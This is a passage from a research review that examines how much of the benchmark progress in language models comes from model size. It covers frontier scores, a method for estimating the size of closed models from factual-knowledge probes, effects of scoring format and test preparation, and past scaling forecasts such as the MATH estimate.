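Families differ much more on the Spelling Bee puzzles. The best Qwen3 model that Tuck and Verma tested, at 32B, reached an F1 of 0.343. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.680 (2.0 times as high) and GPT-5-mini reached 0.761 (2.2 times as high). Within Qwen3, going from 4B to 32B multiplied the score by 1.8.

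Most of the difference was in how many words the models found. GPT-5-mini found 68% of the accepted words and Qwen3-32B found 23%. Of the words they wrote, 89% of GPT-5-mini's and 80% of Qwen's were correct. These last two figures understate the gap in quality, because about 65% of GPT-5-mini's "wrong" answers were real English words that the newspaper's editors had left out, compared with 13% of Qwen's.

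Something other than size must account for much of GPT-5-mini's lead over the Qwen3 models. Within Qwen3, F1 rose by about 0.17 per tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a Qwen3 model would need more than 8 trillion parameters to match GPT-5-mini. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5-mini's size, but the model is one of the company's cheaper ones and is almost certainly far smaller than that.

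The repetition penalty on the Qwen3 models may account for part of the lead, since the closed models ran with their developers' default settings. The penalty is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a rerun without it would take little compute and would show how much it matters.

### How far frontier scores have moved

The best models have improved very quickly on several tests designed to be hard for AI. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

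That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of expert-written questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

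The same announcement reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent scored 2.5%.

| Test | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
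| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

A human baseline defines a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up on the level, so the baseline is stricter than an average person's performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, the best models score far above the average tester, even on the standard setup.

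Most other models still score near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's page lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. These models scored between 61% and 82% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, so they aren't generally weak. The page doesn't label the setup behind each score, and some of the low results might improve with a better setup. Even so, a researcher who tested only models like these in autumn 2026 would have found scores near zero, with little difference between models, on a test that frontier models had already solved.

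A high benchmark score doesn't mean that a model can replace a person at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged their work by the standard applied to human work. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. Because that index is an average, it can hide large differences between families. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on the mathematics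 part of the index but behind it on programming.

### Why size can't take the credit

None of these frontier scores comes with a parameter count, and much else changed between the earlier and later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, but doesn't break down how much each kind of work contributed.

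The best evidence that factors other than model size can matter a great deal comes from runs of a single model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups for that model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
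|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The lowest and highest scores in this table differ by 82 points, though the number of parameters is the same. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI turned on the same two features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings fair if all customers can use them and OpenAI didn't develop them for the test. Even with both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was also better.

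Specialised training can sometimes make up for small size almost entirely. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won a paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, has about 7 million parameters and was built for puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. It scored roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a far larger general-purpose model from October 2026, scored 22.7% and 1.9%.

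Training models to reason can also reduce problems that size doesn't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models make more mistakes on long tasks when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone didn't reduce this effect, but models trained to reason showed less of it. Larger models in the same study were still much better at completing long tasks overall.

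The effect of size is easier to separate from other progress in open models, because their sizes are known. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026; not the lead author of OVO-S-Bench) fitted benchmark scores to both model size and release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points a month, or 24 points a year, on the GPQA Diamond science questions and by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro. Better data and training can therefore close a large part of a gap on these tests without making the model larger.

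Obscure facts are an exception. On Li's own test of factual knowledge, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, while each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points. This makes sense if a model has to store each fact in its weights and can't work it out by reasoning. If people are ahead on a benchmark because they know more rare facts, closing that gap will probably take a larger model or a search tool.

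### Estimating the size of closed models

This link between size and factual knowledge can also work in reverse. If size predicts how many obscure facts a model knows, then the number of facts it knows gives an estimate of its size. Li's method has four steps:

1. Write 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as when a little-known university opened or what a particular computer scientist works on.
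2. Put them to open models of known size. Li used 93, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.
3. Fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size.
4. Ask a closed model the same questions and read its size off the line.

With N in billions of parameters, Li's published slope and estimates imply a line of about

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Solving for N gives

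log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67

which is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% prediction interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

A five-point change in accuracy doubles or halves the estimated parameter count, so anything besides size that affects the score can badly distort the estimate. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion, mainly because Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often. Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

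Scoring rules matter just as much. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis, found two main problems, and got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion.

The first problem was that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper's scoring rule kept them. That version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a tier. This floor of zero helped small models most, because they often guess wrongly. Models below 1B scored about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models above 500B scored 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it.

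The floor raised the small models' scores, which made the fitted line flatter, so the same difference in score corresponded to a bigger difference in size. A model that scored ten points higher got a size estimate 4.8 times as large with the floor, compared with 2.3 times without it. Frontier models score higher than almost all the models used to fit the line, so the floor inflated their estimates most.

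The second problem was that some questions were flawed. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. For one question, about which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Most of the flagged questions were in the harder tiers, which best separate frontier models from the rest.

Benjamin and Lawrence argue that reasonable changes to the method change the estimate of GPT-5.5's size several-fold. They don't claim that it has 1.5 trillion parameters. They think the method's basic idea is sound, and the finding that factual knowledge didn't improve over time at a fixed model size held up in all their checks.

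Li's 4.7 trillion estimate comes from a revised version that responds to this critique. It removes the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and drops 89 faulty questions. The revision hasn't narrowed the range of plausible sizes much, since the new interval has the critics' figure at its bottom and still includes the original 9.7 trillion. Few open models above 1 trillion parameters were available to fit the line, and Li warns that the true uncertainty for models that large is wider than the interval.

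These estimates are too rough to add frontier models to a size curve. An interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters spans a factor of ten, which is wider than many of the open-model sweeps that the added models would extend. For tests of factual knowledge, the comparison would also be circular, because the size estimates are already based on what the models know.

The probes are more useful for deciding which parameter count to plot. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, while active parameters explained 41%. This supports using the total count for tests that mostly require recall, but it provides little evidence about which count to use for tests of reasoning.

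### Frontier models got smaller, then larger

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil estimated that later frontier models were smaller, with around 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and around 400 billion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These estimates are based on speed and price, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and can produce tokens faster. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil calculated how small a model would have to be to make commercial sense at that speed and price, and warned that the result for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

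Erdil gives several reasons for the change. Demand for AI rose sharply after GPT-4, so the cost of running models became more important relative to the cost of training them, which favored training smaller models on more data. Developers also learned to distil large models into smaller ones, and the Chinchilla results had shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Reasoning was another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes many hidden tokens per answer has to be cheap to run.

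Open models provide firmer evidence for the same period, since their sizes are public. By late 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) scored better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. If Erdil's figure for GPT-4 is right, models with less than a tenth of its parameters had overtaken it in under two years.

Erdil expected the shrinking to stop, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Li's probes suggest that frontier models did grow again. By the formula above, GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, and GPT-5.5's estimate is 12 times that. That difference is unlikely to be just noise. The probes give much weaker evidence of the earlier decline. GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to only about 620 billion parameters, so the drop to GPT-4o is well within the error of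 the method.

The largest open models have grown. In 2024, Erdil named Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as one of the largest frontier models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. But both are mixtures of experts, so computation per token has grown much less than total size, if at all.

If these estimates are roughly right, growth in size can't explain the improvement from GPT-4 to the best models of late 2024, because the models got smaller while their scores rose. The gains of 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret because frontier models were probably growing again. Size may well have contributed, but only the developers have the data to work out how much.

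## Experiments that control the training or the test format

Outsiders can't repeat a frontier developer's training to find out how much of the progress came from size, but they can train small models with a single recipe, or change one thing about how they prepare or test released models. Several of these changes made scores rise with model size where they had been flat or falling. Some gaps, though, stayed the same or widened even between models with matching training.

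### One recipe at many sizes

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three large text collections. All the models used the Qwen3 architecture, and a fixed formula determined the training settings from each model's width and compute budget. The budgets ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio usually associated with the Chinchilla paper, these budgets correspond to models of roughly 90 million to 900 million parameters.

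To find out whether scale helps equally on different kinds of text, they compared the loss on one group of texts with the loss on a reference group:

relative loss = (loss on the group) / (loss on the reference group) = γ × F^Δβ

F is training compute, and γ reflects how far behind the group starts. If Δβ is negative, the group catches up as compute grows. If it is zero, the gap stays the same, and if it is positive, the group falls further behind.

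On MMLU, the exam on academic subjects, the losses on different subjects converged as compute increased. With one of the text collections, a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss on science and engineering questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61, narrowing the gap from 0.71 to about 0.05. The gap narrowed less with a collection of filtered web pages, where the loss on humanities questions was still 12% higher at the largest compute budget.

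Loss fell on writing from every country as compute increased, but at different rates. Relative to American writing, each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss on Canadian writing by 0.3% to 0.5%, barely changed it on Singaporean writing, and raised it on Nigerian and Sri Lankan writing by 0.3% to 0.9%. Across ten countries, loss tended to fall faster for those with more English speakers online, which suggests that the amount of relevant training text matters.

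Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of data separately. Increasing size alone moved the varieties closer together or further apart, much as before. Increasing data alone improved all of them at nearly the same rate, so their order stayed the same. (That second test used a model with only 40 million parameters, so it may not apply to larger ones.)

These gaps are between groups of text and involve no human score, and a change in loss of under 1% may make no practical difference. But the models on each curve were trained with the same recipe, so differences in training can't explain why Nigerian English fell behind. Some gaps don't close as models grow, at least over this range.

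The evidence from task scores is messier. Lourie and colleagues found a clean trend on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or jumped suddenly. Larger models can still improve on a task without a clean trend, since a sudden jump is a big improvement that couldn't be predicted from the smaller models' scores.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appear in two sets of training experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one set but changed direction in the other. The two sets differed in details such as model architecture, question format and the number of answer options.

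On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, one set of models showed no trend. These models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and their losses were too similar to reveal one. The trend was visible in the other set, which covered a wider range of losses. A researcher with only the first set could easily have concluded that scale doesn't help with BoolQ.

Held and colleagues attribute much of this irregularity to how researchers format questions and calculate scores, and they found a format in which MMLU scores improve smoothly. This is probably only part of the explanation, since *Small-Scale Experiments* cites later work in which carefully chosen metrics removed only some of the irregularity.

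### How a rising probability can leave the score flat

In 2024, a study of multiple-choice tests located a step in the scoring where much of the trend disappears. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five model families with up to 13B parameters and twelve benchmarks. The usual scoring method has four steps:

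1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option.
2. Convert it back to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Award one point if the right option has the largest share, and none otherwise.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at step 1, about 40% at step 3, and fewer still at step 4.

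The trend weakens at step 3 because the result now depends on the wrong options too. Here is an invented question with four options:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Tempting wrong option | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Each of the other two | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right option's share | 29% | 33% | 50% |
| Points | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining probability goes to text that isn't on the list. From the small model to the medium one, the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting wrong answer both double, so the model still picks the wrong answer and the score doesn't change. The model gets the point only when the probability of the wrong answer stops rising.

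In real tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. This is probably because larger models get better at recognising what kind of answer fits, such as a city name, before they can tell which city is correct. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

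Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is nearly as probable as the right option, so the effects don't cancel. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option, barely helps because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

When accuracy is flat, the probability that models assign to the right answers is worth checking, if available. If that probability rises with model size, the larger models are improving in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. Accuracy may still not rise, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

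Loss has a similar weakness. It measures the probability of the correct token but ignores whether another token ranks higher, as Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*. They propose measuring how often the correct token is among the model's top predictions and fitting a scaling law to that instead.

The layout of the question also affects how clear the trend is. Held and colleagues tried three layouts of MMLU:

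| Layout | Variation in loss explained by scale | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List the options, score only the letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| Don't list the options, score the answer's text | 68% | 57.7% |
| List the options, score the letter and the text | 61% | 81.3% |

The usual layout, with a letter for each option, gives the highest accuracy but by far the least predictable loss. Scoring each option's letter and text together keeps nearly all of the accuracy and most of the predictability, so it seems a sensible default for comparing model sizes.

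### Ranking statements or choosing a letter

Even with the same models and questions, the test format can determine whether scores rise steeply with model size or barely change. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) gave 88,910 multiple-choice questions to 95 open models from 15 families, with 0.1B to 104B parameters.

In the prompted version, the model received the question with its options and had to reply with a letter. For the ranking version, a separate language model turned each option into a statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The researchers then calculated the probability the tested model assigned to each statement, and counted the answer as right if the correct statement was the most probable.

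Prompted accuracy rose steeply, roughly with the logarithm of model size, while ranking accuracy rose slowly and stayed within a narrow range. Small models were often better at ranking than at answering, but large models were much better at answering. Instruction tuning improved prompted answers, which then overtook ranking at a smaller model size, but it had little effect on ranking.

Bondielli and colleagues suggest that prompted scores reflect both how well the model's probabilities favour the right answer and how well the model can compare options and reply in the required form. If so, part of the steep rise in these scores comes from larger models getting better at taking multiple-choice tests.

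Ranking may be an insensitive way to measure knowledge, so the flat ranking curve doesn't show that larger models know little more than small ones. A statement can be probable because its words are common, whether or not it is true. The two most probable statements were also usually almost tied, so small differences in wording could decide which ranked first.

An earlier check on 51 models also scored answers by probability, but kept the question and the full list of options in the model's input. The slope was not detectably different from the slope for prompted answers, so scoring by probability doesn't flatten the curve by itself. The flattening seems to depend on whether the input lists the options together.

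### More attempts at each problem

When a model nearly always fails, a test with one attempt per problem can't detect much improvement. If a small model solves a problem in one of every 1,000 attempts and a larger model solves it in three, both will almost certainly fail when given one attempt each. With 1,000 attempts each, the chance of at least one success is 63% for the small model and 95% for the larger one.

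Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this effect on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with snapshots saved during training. For each number of attempts, they fitted

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

The pass rate is the share of problems that a model solves at least once, and C is training compute. A larger α means that the part that depends on compute shrinks faster as compute grows. For the same models, α rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to about 0.33 with many attempts, which is a much steeper trend.

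E₀ is the part that no amount of training compute would remove. It fell from about 2 with one attempt to zero by about 100 attempts. Taken literally, the curve for one attempt predicts that models like these would never solve more than e⁻², or 14%, of the problems, while the curve for 100 attempts has no such ceiling.

The researchers also fitted the one-attempt results with parameters and tokens as separate terms. In this fit E₀ was 3.87, which would put the ceiling at 2%. Since the two fits use the same results and disagree by a factor of seven, neither is a good guide to what larger models could do.

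Giving a model repeated attempts is useful for finding out whether it is starting to solve a hard problem, but less useful for measuring the gap to human performance. A model with 100 attempts has an advantage over a person with one, and someone still has to pick the right answer out of the 100.

### Asking large models to be brief

Performance sometimes falls as models get larger. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 problems from five common benchmarks. Models with at least 70B parameters did clearly better than models with up to 10B on 715 of the problems. The smaller models did better on 115 problems (7.7% of the total), by an average of 28.4 points.

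The other 655 problems showed no clear difference. On 402 of those, almost all the models were right or almost all were wrong.

Hakim suspected that large models were making mistakes because they wrote too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts. The standard prompt set no limit on length, the second asked for a brief answer, and the third asked for the answer alone.

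| | Standard prompt | Brief answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (% correct) | 84.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Large models (% correct) | 40.2 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| Small models' lead (points) | 44.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

With the brief prompt, the large models' median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 points. On the GSM8K problems, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. On the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, they went from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 ahead. On BoolQ, the brief prompt didn't help, and the small models' lead grew slightly.

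Brevity may not explain all of this. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so any new wording will turn some of their wrong answers into right ones, even if length has no effect. The same effect should have lowered the small models' scores, but they lost only 3.1 points, so it probably isn't the whole explanation either. Testing a reworded prompt with no request for brevity would have helped to separate the two effects.

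Small models may also have done better on many of the 115 problems by chance. The paper's list of models includes 19 with up to 10B parameters but only four with 70B or more, though its text gives the numbers as 10 and 11. If every model independently had a 60% chance of solving a given problem, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of 27 percentage points, which is about as large as the small models' average lead.

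The prompts differ in their format instructions as well as their length. The standard multiple-choice prompt doesn't specify how to present the answer, while the brief one requires the letter and one sentence of explanation. A program extracted the answers and marked a response wrong if it couldn't find one. Responses also had a limit of 512 tokens. Some of the large models' failures may therefore have been correct answers that the program missed or that the limit cut off.

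The "large" group in the retest included a 32B model and a 67B model, both below Hakim's own threshold for large models. Hakim also describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound, because the large models in the retest started with an unusually wide gap.

Whatever the cause, giving every model the same prompt can put the large ones at a disadvantage, but the effect on a whole benchmark is modest. If the brief prompt added 26 points on those 115 problems and changed nothing elsewhere, the large models' overall score would rise by about 2 points.

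### The same preparation for every model

Models also differ in how much they have been trained for a given kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". It differs from leakage because a model can be trained on multiple-choice questions that don't include any from the benchmark. Some developers include such material in pretraining, and others choose their training data partly by checking which mix improves benchmark scores.

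One study compared base models trained before November 2023 with later ones, using 56 models that ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only about half a point on each benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

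A further experiment supports this explanation. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by the probability a model gives to each answer's text, without listing the options in the prompt. In that format, newer and older models did about equally well. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so the lead probably came from practice with lettered options. The lead almost disappeared once every model had the same practice.

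Fine-tuning also changed how scores varied with model size. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at about chance on MMLU, so comparing models within that family would have shown no benefit from size. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family looked far better than Pythia or Meta's Llama 2 before fine-tuning, but afterward all three families followed nearly the same trend against training compute.

Before practice, the older models scored above chance on MMLU only at about 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train the 6.9B Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, they scored above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute used to train the 410M model. A log-linear trend explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it. The small models could already benefit from scale, but this didn't show in their scores until they had learned the test format.

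These curves use training compute rather than model size. Llama 3 8B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, and training the two took similar amounts of compute because the smaller model was trained on far more text. The two models would be in almost the same place on a chart of score against compute, while a chart of score against size would make it look as if size hardly matters.

This also makes it harder to interpret gains over time at a fixed size, such as Li's estimate of 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond. Some of that gain may come from more training compute per parameter, and some from more training on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found signs of the same effect on GPQA and four other benchmarks, and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

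Equal preparation is harder to arrange for a new human-written benchmark. A few hundred questions leave nothing to spare for practice, and similar material may not exist. It may not help, either, as with the specialised video and spatial models that did worse at map-building on OVO-S-Bench. (Those models had all had different training, though, so that wasn't a test of equal preparation.)

### How large the controlled models were

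The experiments that control training best use the smallest models. Held and colleagues' largest compute budget was 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training Qwen3-32B, which is only a mid-scale model, on 36 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 70,000 times as much.

The repeated-attempts study gives an idea of how far such curves can extrapolate. The study held out the results of the largest Pythia model and tried to predict them from models that used less compute. The predictions became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. This result comes from one model family and 128 problems, so it isn't a general rule. If the same limit applied to Held and colleagues' models, their curves would be useful up to about 10²² FLOPs, which is 1/700 of Qwen3-32B's training compute.

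Held and colleagues fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on their own models, including an extra, larger one with 8B parameters, and the curve also worked for released OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. This supports the link between loss and accuracy on MMLU, but it doesn't test whether the gaps between varieties of English keep changing at the same rate in larger models.

Researchers who change only the test can use much larger released models, but then the training recipe varies along with size. For example, the four models in Hakim's study with at least 70B parameters were all from the Llama family, while the small models came from many developers.

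Most of these experiments also use benchmarks that are fairly easy by current standards, and none measures the gap to human performance. Still, they give a researcher who finds a flat curve on a hard benchmark good reason to try another format, several attempts per problem or equal preparation before attributing the flatness to the models. If the curve then rises, at least part of the flatness came from the measurement. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 70B parameters or fewer, so it is still unknown whether the curve would keep rising beyond that size.

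## Past forecasts from size trends and what happened

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups extrapolated a size trend far beyond the models they could test, or inferred from a flat trend that larger models wouldn't help. Many of these claims can now be checked against later results. Two forecasts about mathematics were far off, although the researchers were right about more than one would guess from the errors alone.

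### 40% on MATH

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40% of them. Their scores show where the number comes from:

| Model | Preparation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | Practice exercises, then fine-tuning | 5.4 |
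| GPT-2 0.3B | Practice exercises, then fine-tuning | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 0.7B | Practice exercises, then fine-tuning | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | Practice exercises, then fine-tuning | 6.9 |
| GPT-3 13B | Fine-tuning only | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 13B | Eight examples in the prompt | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | Eight examples in the prompt | 5.2 |

From the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, the gain for each tenfold increase in size is

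b = (6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(1.5/0.1) = 1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.28

At 1.28 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 33.1 / 1.28, or about 26, tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that gives roughly 10³⁵ parameters.

The calculation extrapolates across 26 orders of magnitude in model size from data that cover a little over one. The test set has 5,000 problems, so the 1.5-point difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points if we don't pair the answers. Repeating the calculation with the ends of the 95% confidence interval for that difference gives estimates from 10²⁵ to more than 10⁷⁸ parameters. The choice of curve matters as much. A logistic trend through the same two scores reaches 40% near 10¹⁹ parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude below the original estimate but still impossible to build.

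The GPT-3 models don't fit the line. The 175B model scored 5.2%, while the line gives about 9.5% at that size. But GPT-3 had not trained on the practice exercises, a collection of more than five million problems, because OpenAI's service didn't allow it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that those exercises were worth about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. So the paper already contained good evidence that suitable data could produce gains that increasing model size was not producing.

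The human baseline came from only six university students, who each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 problems, or 40% to 90%. The 40% in the forecast matches the score of one student who didn't like mathematics, and a score of 40% on 20 problems has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Models passed 40% in June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by further training Google's PaLM models on scientific papers and web pages with the mathematical notation kept intact. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) had announced the largest PaLM model that April in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. The prompts for both PaLM and Minerva included four worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. With majority voting, a model attempts each problem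 many times (256 for the two smaller sizes, 64 for the largest) and submits its most common answer.

| MATH score (%) | 8B | 62B | 540B | Size for 40%, on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 | About 10¹⁹ |
| Minerva | 14.1 | 27.6 | 33.6 | About 2 trillion |
| Minerva with voting | 25.4 | 43.4 | 50.3 | Passed at 62B |

The last column uses the same method as the 2021 forecast, with a line through the smallest and largest models. Further training and voting took the required size from ten billion billion parameters to under 62 billion, without any change to the models' architecture. (An S-curve through the PaLM scores would have given about 40 trillion, which is far closer but still hundreds of times too high.)

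Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "simply using bigger versions of today's Transformers will not solve our task", and PaLM's result supports them. Their trend line gives 10.2% at 540B parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%. They also called for new methods, which did follow, although it is debatable whether training on more mathematics text counts as the algorithmic breakthrough they had in mind.

The forecast was wrong because it treated the gain from increasing model size as a fixed property of the task, when it also depends on the training data. Minerva, which was further trained on data suited to the task, gained about 11 points for each tenfold increase in size, more than eight times the GPT-2 rate. That probably understates the benefit of size, because the 540B model had seen only 26 billion tokens of the new data, compared with 109 billion for the 62B model.

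When Hendrycks and colleagues had the 1.5B GPT-2 model write a solution before its answer, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes made the rest of the solution go wrong. They also expected that writing out steps would help once models could do it more reliably, and this later happened.

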